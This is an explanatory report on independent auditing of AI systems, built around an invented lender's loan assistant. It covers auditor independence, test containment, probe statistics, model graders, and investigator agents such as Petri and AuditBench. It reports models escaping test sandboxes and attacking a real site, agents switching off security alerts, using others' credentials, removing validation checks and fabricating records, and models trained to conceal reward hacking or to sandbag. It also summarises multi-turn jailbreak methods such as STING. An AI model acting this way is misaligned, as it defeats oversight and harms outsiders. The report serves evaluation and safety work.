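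There is no agreed standard, but OpenAI could draw on published proposals. METR had described its ideal assessment in October. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the assessment it agreed to is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

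Two months before the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. One condition is that companies use several expert organisations, and OpenAI's programme does reasonably well on it. Transluce's refusal of payment goes further than the letter's requirement on independence, which rules out only rewards that depend on the findings.

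The published terms do not fully meet the letter's other three conditions. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Transluce's terms let OpenAI request the redaction of "other non-public information", which could cover almost any internal information. The letter's conditions also include protection against retaliation, such as lawsuits and loss of funding, but Transluce's published terms contain no such protection. The last condition is access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations. OpenAI's terms provide much less access than this.

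Still, the pilots give assessors more access than outsiders usually get. Assessors can study a model during training, when its developer can still change course, and Apollo and Transluce have kept the right to explain what hindered them. The narrow access hardly weakens any evidence of subversion that Apollo finds, but if it finds none, readers will need the list of what it couldn't see before they can be reassured by the result.

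### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Even honest evaluators can have reasons to go easy on a company. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example for auditor independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency refused the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant one. Losing customers hurt an agency immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating came years later and never threatened the firm's survival.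 Scholl expects private AI auditors to respond to the same incentives by competing on speed and cost.

The analogy fits any arrangement in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. The AI case may be worse in two respects. First, an agency that upset a bank lost a fee, but an evaluator who upsets a developer can also lose access to the unreleased models it needs to evaluate. Second, refusing payment doesn't remove the incentive to avoid upsetting the developer. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027 on terms that the two haven't finalised. There is no sign that this has influenced its work.

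The other problem is weak demand for strict auditors. Scholl points out that people who buy a building want a strict fire code because they don't want the building to burn down. Buyers of AI may not want the same strictness, because much of the harm can fall on others. If the loan assistant wrongly turns people away, most of the harm falls on those people, and the lender may be happy with a lenient auditor.

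Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Developers would no longer pay their auditors directly, but if each developer could still choose its own auditor, auditors would have to please developers to get work. A pool also wouldn't give auditors access to unreleased models.

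Someone other than the auditee could assign the auditor, perhaps by a random draw among qualified firms. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. This is a serious objection to schemes that rely on a market to drive progress, but it matters less to a borrower or regulator who mainly wants an honest answer. The most robust design would combine pooled funding, outside assignment and a duty on the developer to grant access, and none of these works well alone.

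Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards that don't need a new institution: compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the protocols for its programme.

The invented lender both pays and chooses, so its contract has to do most of the work:

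- The fee is fixed, and the lender owes it whatever the auditor finds.
- The lender has ten working days to correct factual errors in the draft, but it can't change the conclusions.
- The lender can redact only customer data, security details and the vendor's trade secrets, and the report marks every redaction.
- The full report goes to the board's risk committee at the same time as it goes to the head of lending, who wants to launch.

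The last term matters because the head of lending makes the release decision and also has the most to lose from a delay. These terms don't make the auditor fully independent, since the lender can still hire someone else next year.

### Keeping the tests contained

An auditor can cause harm too. OpenAI describes an outside evaluation in which its models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so one model attacked the real site, then found and used login details for it. Irregular ran the evaluation, and according to an ITPro headline, its misconfigurations were also behind incidents at Meta and Anthropic.

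In the July breach, by contrast, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the trouble began two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team also noticed that agents working on unrelated tasks in separate environments were communicating with each other. If this account is right, people had warnings well before any outside company was harmed.

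The test network should block all outside connections by default, because telling a model that it is offline doesn't stop it from connecting. Before every run, the auditor should confirm the block works by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Fictional targets need names that can't belong to anyone, such as those ending in ".test", which internet authorities have reserved for this purpose. All passwords and customer records in the test environment should be fake. Tests of hacking ability also need a second, separate barrier, because the July models got through the first one.

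**Monitoring.** Somebody has to watch while the tests run, because logs read a week later can explain an attack but can't prevent it. Software should raise an alarm at any attempt to connect to the outside, any use of an unknown password and any contact between tests that are meant to be separate. This software should run outside the test environment, where the model can't alter it.

The auditor and auditee should agree in writing beforehand which events end a test, and name a person on duty who can end it without asking permission. A single unexplained outside connection should be enough to end the test. The person on duty then cuts the connection, cancels the passwords and keeps the logs. If the test has touched an outsider's system, the contract should say who tells the outsider and how soon. Testing resumes only after someone has found the cause, a rule that will sometimes delay a launch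 because of a harmless glitch.

A careless test of the lender's assistant could use its credit-file tool to open a real person's credit record, or leave a search on the record that another lender later sees. The auditor therefore replaces the live credit files with invented ones in the same format. This makes the test copy slightly different from the product, so the auditor records the change and checks the live connection separately, using the files of a few staff members who have agreed to it.

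## Probing outputs: choosing prompts, grading answers and counting failures

Once a contained test copy is ready, the auditor can send the system chosen inputs and grade its answers. Because the lender's decision affects 200,000 conversations a month, its auditor needs more than the rough impression anyone could get by typing in questions and counting the bad answers. The auditor also has to know what the questions represent, how reliable the grades are and how much the count could be off by chance.

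Published guidance helps with only part of this. NIST's January 2026 draft covers automated benchmarks, from defining the objective and selecting benchmarks to running them and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. The NAAIMES guide doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret results. The invented lender's auditor has to do both, because no public benchmark includes questions about the lender's early-repayment fee.

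### Building the probe set

A probe set is the collection of inputs the auditor will send. Part of it should resemble ordinary use. The lender's assistant has no users yet, so the auditor draws 80 situations at random from telephone records, website searches and complaint letters, and words each one five ways, making 400 questions. If those sources are representative, the share of wrong answers estimates how often ordinary borrowers will get one. But people who phone may ask different things from people who type, and 80 situations will almost certainly miss a problem that one borrower in 5,000 brings.

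For rare problems, the auditor writes probes aimed at the hazards in the scope document. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper by practitioners with examples from cybersecurity, recommends designing each test from a threat model, which is an account of who could cause which harm and how. For each hazard, the auditor also writes harmless requests that look similar. Anthropic's self-harm tests include clearly concerning requests, benign ones such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction. The lender's auditor might ask how to take out a loan in a dead father's name, how to close a dead father's account, and how to "sort out Dad's loan". Anthropic runs its tests without a system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, but the lender's auditor should leave the system prompt in because borrowers will use the assembled product.

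Hazard probes estimate how often the assistant fails when a hazard comes up, but not how often it will come up. Mixing them with ordinary questions produces a meaningless average. Suppose the assistant gets 20 of 200 questions about arrears wrong and 2 of 200 other questions. The pooled error rate is 5.5%. If only 5% of real questions concern arrears, the rate that borrowers would experience is

$$0.05 \times 10\% + 0.95 \times 1\% \approx 1.5\%$$

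The auditor should report the 10% as well, because borrowers in arrears are the ones whom a wrong answer hurts most.

The auditor also sends some prompts repeatedly, at the temperature the product will use. An overall error rate of 3% could mean that every question fails 3% of the time, or that 3% of the questions fail every time. In the first case, a borrower who asks again will probably get the right answer. In the second, everyone who asks one of the failing questions is misled, perhaps because a document in the policy folder is wrong. Sending 50 of the questions 20 times each would distinguish the two cases, but only for those 50 questions.

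Finally, the auditor keeps some of the questions secret. The lender's engineers will reasonably want to see which questions the assistant failed so that they can repair it, but they could fix only its answers to those questions and leave the fault in place. The auditor might draw a third of the questions at random and never show them to the lender. If the repaired assistant does much better on the shared questions than on the secret ones, the repair was probably superficial, although a small secret portion can reveal only large differences.

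### Refusals and longer conversations

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request at a time and count how often it refuses. Anthropic criticised both practices in November 2026. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. The definition covers well-meant but high-risk requests, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Counting refusals can't show whether the model answered that question well.

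Refusing to answer can itself do harm. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company on conversations about suicide: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A model that refused every such question could still score well on a test of refusals. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. It asks for the same in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme for outside researchers.

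The lender's main criterion has this flaw. An assistant that answered every question about fees with "please call us" would never misstate a fee, so it would pass despite being useless. The lender and the auditor add a second criterion that the assistant must answer at least 90% of the questions whose answers are in the policy documents, and they record this as a change to the scope.

Anthropic objects to testing with single prompts because people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a good first reply is weak evidence that the fifth will be good. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the company's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to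 target vulnerable people.

*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations. Cisco compared attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that got a model to break its rules. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose roughly ninefold, to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high rate on single prompts to about 8% in conversations, the lowest of the 15. Ranking the models by their single-prompt rates therefore gives a different order from ranking them by their conversation rates.

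These models are no longer the newest. Cisco also used different techniques in the two tests, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. The choice of technique matters. Cisco (2026) reports that within each strategy, such as role-play or gradual escalation, the most and least exposed models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Settings also matter, since turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its rate from 88%.

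Independent academic work supports the general finding. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, built a program called STING that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and adapts each request to the last reply. They tested it on 176 tasks with models that could use tools. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that some models completed harmful tasks about twice as often as in single-prompt tests.

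Ordinary borrowers can pressure an assistant into changing a correct answer without meaning to. For example, a borrower asks about the early-repayment fee and gets the right answer. He then says that a friend paid nothing, that he's sure the branch told him the same, and that he only needs a yes or no. An auditor who stops after the first answer won't find out whether the assistant changes it in response.

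To test this, the auditor can write fixed conversations or have another AI model play the borrower. Fixed conversations are easy to repeat, but the next scripted line may make no sense after an unexpected answer. According to Kumari, Anthropic prefers a simulated user, which can respond to what the model wrote, so conversations develop differently each time. But simulated borrowers may be more articulate and patient than real ones. The auditor should compare some of these conversations with real telephone transcripts before relying on the results.

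Anthropic counts a whole conversation as failed if the model gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule is sensible, but it measures failures per conversation rather than per answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a conversation with five answers has a $1-0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$ chance of containing a wrong one. An assistant with this error rate would meet a 2% failure limit per answer but exceed a 2% limit per conversation, so the scope has to state which one applies. For simplicity, the lender's figures below assume one question about loan terms per conversation.

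### Grading by people

Graders need a rubric, a written rule for grading answers. Under the lender's rubric, an answer is wrong if a borrower who acted on it would pay more or miss a deadline. The scope left open whether omitting an exception is an error. Under this rubric, it is an error if the omission would cost the borrower money.

A rubric that only compares answers with a key can fail good ones. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, handling a flight booking, found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better solution, but failed the test as written. Similarly, a lender's key might give the fee for early repayment. If the assistant correctly points out that the borrower is still within the cancellation period and owes no fee, a rigid grader would mark the answer wrong. Graders should be able to refer such answers to a third person.

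Two people grade every answer separately, without seeing each other's grades or knowing which version of the assistant produced it. Their agreement is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose both graders mark 8 of the 400 answers wrong, each marks another 4 that the other accepts, and they both accept the remaining 384. They agree on 98% of the answers, which sounds excellent. But each grader marked only 3% as wrong, so two people handing out that many bad grades at random would agree 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

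$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.980 - 0.942}{1 - 0.942} \approx 0.66$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.66, the graders share an understanding of the rubric but still disagree on 8 of the 16 answers that at least one of them marked wrong. A third grader reviews those 8 and finds 4 wrong, which, added to the 8 that both graders marked wrong, gives 12 wrong answers in 400.

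### How much 12 wrong answers can establish

The observed error rate is 3.0%, but another 400 questions would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors calculated 95% intervals for many such tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

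With an observed rate $\hat p$ of 0.03, a sample size $n$ of 400 and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. The lender requires an upper bound below 2%, so the assistant fails.

The criterion requires evidence that the error rate is low, and 12 wrong answers in 400 don't provide it. The auditor hasn't proved that the true rate is above 2% either, since the interval starts at 1.7%. With 400 independent answers, the assistant would have passed only with two or fewer wrong.

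This rule makes small tests hard to pass, which gives the lender a reason to pay for a larger one. With 800 independent answers, an assistant could get at most 8 wrong and still pass. Even then, an assistant whose true error rate was 1% would pass only about 59% of the time, because it would often get nine or more wrong by chance.

**Clustering.** The 400 answers come from 80 situations, each worded five ways, so they aren't independent, although the calculation so far has treated them as if they were. If the assistant has the wrong fee for one kind of loan, it will probably misstate the fee in several wordings. Suppose the 12 errors fall in only five situations, with four in one, three in each of two others, and one in each of the last two. The correlation between answers from the same situation is then about 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that a failure in one wording makes failure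 in the others no more likely, and 1 would mean that all five wordings always fail or succeed together.

With $m$ wordings per situation and a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{400}{1+4\times 0.5} \approx 133$$

The 400 answers contain about as much information as 133 independent ones. Using 133 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to between 1.2% and 7.5%. At the upper end, 15,000 borrowers a month would get a wrong answer, compared with 10,400 under the first calculation. The lender's assistant fails either way, but treating the answers as independent could let an assistant that should fail pass. The remedy is to write more situations, because extra wordings of the same situations cannot raise the effective sample above 160 while the correlation stays at 0.5.

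In 2026, NIST published a statistical report, AI 800-3, that deals with a related problem. Accuracy on a fixed list of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions are different quantities, and Executive Gov notes that they may require different calculations. A buyer nearly always wants to know the second. The report recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how hard each question is as well as how well each AI model does. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly follows

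$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b_j$$

where $a_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the easiness of the question. The method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so it can carry the uncertainty from the choice of questions into the final interval.

NIST tested this method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found it often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. According to the NIST abstract, it can also show how much of the variation comes from different sources. The advantage depends on the statistical model fitting the data. For a lender testing one assistant on 80 situations, the effective-sample calculation is cruder but easier for the board to check.

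Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 independent simulated conversations with ordinary borrowers, and the assistant never reveals another customer's information. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were $p$, the probability of 1,000 clean conversations would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. That value is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate. After $n$ clean trials, the bound is about $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

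With 200,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean up to 600 privacy breaches. To lower that bound to one a month, the auditor would need about 600,000 test conversations without a breach, three times what the assistant will handle in a month. For failures this serious, the lender can't rely on probing alone. It should restrict the credit-file tool to the logged-in customer's file, and the auditor should test that restriction directly.

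### Grading by models

Human grading is slow. At five minutes an answer, two people grading all 400 need 33 hours each, and evaluators often don't have that long. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Evaluators therefore turn to AI models that can grade thousands of answers overnight.

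Kumari lists several weaknesses of model graders, drawn from Anthropic's paper. They may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. They may also accept a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. The lender's auditor should therefore use a grader from a different developer than the assistant's model, and check whether it gives longer answers better grades even when they are no more accurate.

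Some judgements are beyond current graders. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5. They used the scores to form pairs with a preferred proposal, then tested whether models preferred the same one. The best available estimate of agreement among human researchers was 77%, and Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached 60%, where guessing would give 50%. There were only 92 pairs, so a 95% interval around the model's score runs from about 50% to 69%. Checking a fee against a policy document is much easier than judging a research proposal, so this result is weak evidence about the lender's grader. An auditor should still measure human agreement first, because when people agree only 77% of the time, a model can't do much better on the same labels.

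The auditor validates a grader by running it on answers that people have already graded. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly wrong answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct answers that it leaves alone. Suppose the lender's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 500 of 10,000 answers, or 5%. The true error rate is then

$$\frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.05 + 0.98 - 1}{0.80 + 0.98 - 1} \approx 3.8\%$$

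The counts behind this figure look like this.

| Invented case | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 308 | 77 | 385 |
| Correct answers | 192 | 9,423 | 9,615 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Nearly two flags in five are false, even with a specificity of 98%, because there are 25 times as many correct answers as wrong ones. Having people review the 500 flags would remove the false ones, but it wouldn't find the 77 errors the grader missed. To estimate how many errors were missed, people also have to grade a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted.

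The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how precisely the validation measured the grader's errors. Suppose the auditor based the 98% on 200 correct answers, of which the grader wrongly flagged 4. By the Wilson formula, the true rate of false flags could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.0%. Even with the sensitivity held at 80%, the corrected error rate could then range from about 5.3% down to zero. The lender would have learned less from the 10,000 automated grades than from the 400 human ones.

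With 2,000 correct answers and 40 false flags, the range narrows to between 3.0% and 4.5%, which is clearly above the pass mark. But anyone who has paid people to grade 2,000 answers could have estimated the error rate from those grades almost as precisely. The automated grader saves money only if the auditor reuses it, for instance on repeated samples or the next version of the assistant. Its accuracy may change when the kinds of error change. A grader that catches 95% of misquoted rates may catch only 40% of omitted exceptions, so after the engineers fix the misquoted rates, the old estimate that it catches 80% of errors would be far too high.

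### Contaminated questions, wording and real use

A test set is contaminated if the model learned from its questions or answers before the test. The model can then score well by recognising a question instead of working out the answer. According to Kumari, Anthropic recommends fresh and varied questions and warns that models may find shortcuts to a passing score when questions are predictable or the test environment exposes the answers. Gray Swan doesn't publish the benchmark questions for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for 78 model releases, to keep them out of training data. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will first cover models that handle images as well as text.

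The lender could contaminate its own test. If an engineer adds the auditor's sample questions and answers to the policy folder as an FAQ, the retrieval step will find them and the assistant will copy the answers. The auditor can search the folder for the test questions before each run. Nobody outside the vendor can directly check whether the model itself is contaminated, but the auditor can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the error rate rises.

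**Wording.** Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that seemingly minor choices can change results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open and how the options are ordered. Borrowers won't give the assistant four options to choose from, so the lender's auditor uses only open questions. The five wordings of each situation add little to the sample size, but they can show that the assistant answers "What is the early settlement charge?" correctly and gets "whats it cost to pay it off early" wrong. The auditor should report the error rate for each style of question, since borrowers who write informally may have less financial experience.

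An auditor can also vary the language of a prompt. The EPFL researchers expected their attacks to work better in languages with less training data, but found similar rates of harmful task completion in all seven languages they tested. That isn't evidence that an assistant explains loan terms equally well in seven languages. If the lender wants to add Polish, somebody has to write the questions and grade the answers in Polish.

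Even well-chosen questions may not predict how the system behaves with customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one way to reduce this difference, which is to take real conversations, remove the identifying details, and have several models continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another model imitates the tools' responses from a recorded session. This covers a wider range of real tasks than an invented test and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested, though inconsistent tool responses can still reveal the simulation and change the model's behaviour.

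OpenAI also compared test results with behaviour in production. Models that often reasoned about what a test wanted respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so their test scores made them look worse than they were. The models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one would misbehave. If the same is true of the lender's assistant, its auditor can be more confident about which of two models makes fewer errors than about whether either will have an error rate of exactly 3%.

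Nobody has used the assistant yet, so the auditor tests it on two years of web chats between borrowers and the lender's human staff. The auditor removes names and account numbers, cuts each chat off just before a staff member answered a question about loan terms, and has the assistant answer instead. The staff's answers can't serve as the answer key, because fees have changed and staff make mistakes too. But the auditor also grades those answers with the same rubric, against the documents in force at the time, to find the staff's error rate. The lender had only a guess at that rate when it set the 2% pass mark.

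## Searching for behaviour nobody listed in advance

The lender's 400 questions measure how often the assistant gets loan terms wrong, but they can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI has disclosed a fault that would have been hard to foresee. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a user told an agent inside the company not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. It might well have passed a test of whether it obeyed instructions about Slack.

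Suppose the invented assistant presses borrowers to move their debts to the lender whenever they mention another bank. If borrowers do so in one conversation in 100, 2,000 of them a month would get the sales pitch. The chance that none of the auditor's 80 randomly drawn situations mentions another bank is $0.99^{80} \approx 45\%$. Even if one does, the graders may miss the pitch, because they are checking loan terms and every fee in the answer may be correct.

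To find a fault like this, the auditor has to search without a fixed list. The auditor starts with a hypothesis, perhaps that a sales slogan in the system prompt makes the assistant pushy, then writes 20 varied conversations and reads the answers in full. The assistant makes the pitch in nine of them. Some of those mention a credit card but no other bank, so the auditor now suspects that any debt held elsewhere triggers the pitch, and tests again.

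These conversations can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the auditor wrote them to provoke the sales pitch and kept changing them until it appeared. Once the hypothesis is clear, the auditor needs a new set of realistic conversations, some with outside debts and some without, and a rubric that defines what counts as a pitch.

Reading conversations this closely is slow, so auditors can hand much of the work to an investigator agent, a language model with tools and instructions to investigate another model.

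### Petri, an open-source investigator

Anthropic released the auditing tool Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Britain's AI Security Institute also uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. In each audit, an auditor model runs a conversation with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript.

The auditor works from a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to explore. One built-in seed concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor invents the user, writes a system prompt and converses with the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can roll back the conversation and try another approach. The judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and cites the messages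 behind each score. Running all of the over 170 built-in seeds typically takes a few hours.

Petri is now in its third version, and Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as neutral. The new version separates the auditor from the target, which makes either one easier to adapt. It also works with Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, so an auditor can use Petri to look for a problem and Bloom to measure it.

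The lender's auditor would have to write new seeds, since the built-in ones weren't written with borrowers in mind. One seed might describe a borrower in arrears who keeps asking for reassurance. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds invite the behaviour. A sycophancy score of 2 out of 10 would therefore make a poor pass mark, but a jump from 2 to 5 after a change to the system prompt would be worth investigating.

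### Testing the search with planted faults

An auditor who searches for a week and finds nothing needs some idea of how likely the search was to find a fault if there were one. One way to estimate this is to have someone else plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model whose objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. It also mentions a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

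Four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, which can start fresh each time, and gave it many more models to investigate.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are conspicuous, such as always flattering the user, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One set of copies gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

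For each of the 14 behaviours, the researchers trained two copies on example conversations and two on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained every copy not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for one copy in each pair and a stronger one for the other. That gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that could chat with the target and, in 12 of the 13 configurations, had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. Another model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. There were 16 runs for each model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

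Several of the extra tools changed how the agent could prompt the target. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. Honesty steering instead alters the network's internal activity to push it towards honest answers.

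| Available to the agent besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The Petri result is weaker evidence against the tool than it seems, because the researchers used the first version with its default seeds, many of which were about high-stakes sabotage. They gave the agent the resulting transcripts to read, which helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent identified the models that defer to mistaken users, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified the models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone.

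White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. With sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into recognisable patterns, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 with chat alone. With scaffolded text completion, which requires no access to the model's internals, it detected the bias in 15.

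The invented lender has no access to the weights, so its auditor has to use black-box tools. The best of these need control over the format of the conversation, which a vendor may not offer. Meridian Labs switches prefilling off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it. The auditor should ask about control over the format when negotiating access, since typing into the website's chat box gives only the 35.5% configuration.

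### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Several tools produced relevant evidence but did not help the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest three causes.

The agent often barely used the tool it was given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer chose the prompts.

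Some tools also misled the agent. Models under honesty steering often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

In other runs, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

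The gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available even in 2026. Until then, a person should read some of the raw conversations as well as the agent's conclusions. A debt adviser who saw the lender's assistant mention consolidation loans in six unrelated conversations might recognise a problem that the agent had labelled "helpful suggestions".

### What planted faults can show about natural ones

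When researchers plant faults in a model, they know what a search should find and can count what it missed. OpenAI's auditing agents, which get a large amount of computing power to hunt for failures, have found many natural faults. According to Infobae, they caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way, and fabricating records without telling the user. These finds show that the method works on natural faults, but nobody can tell how many others the agents missed.

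The success rates from AuditBench probably don't transfer directly to natural faults. The researchers trained each behaviour in deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces in a network than a fault that develops gradually over months of ordinary training. The rates also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. The average across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group. Nobody knows which of the two groups natural faults resemble more.

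An average can also overstate how much repeated searching would help with the faults that are hardest to find. If every fault had a 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, five runs would find it 89% of the time. But with chat alone, the agent detected the bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on the model described earlier. At that rate, five runs would find it only 28% of the time.

The lender's auditor can still use planted faults to check their search. The lender controls the system prompt and the policy folder, so an engineer could make ten altered copies of the assistant. One copy might play down late fees when a borrower sounds anxious, and another might discourage complaints. The searchers shouldn't know which copies have faults or what the faults are. If they find eight of the ten, the 95% interval for their success rate on faults of this kind is 49% to 94%. That range is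 wide, and it is a poor guide to faults in the vendor's weights, but it is better evidence than the searchers' confidence in their own thoroughness.

### False alarms

AuditBench counted a run as a success if one of ten guesses was right, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones. Someone at the lender would have to investigate all ten.

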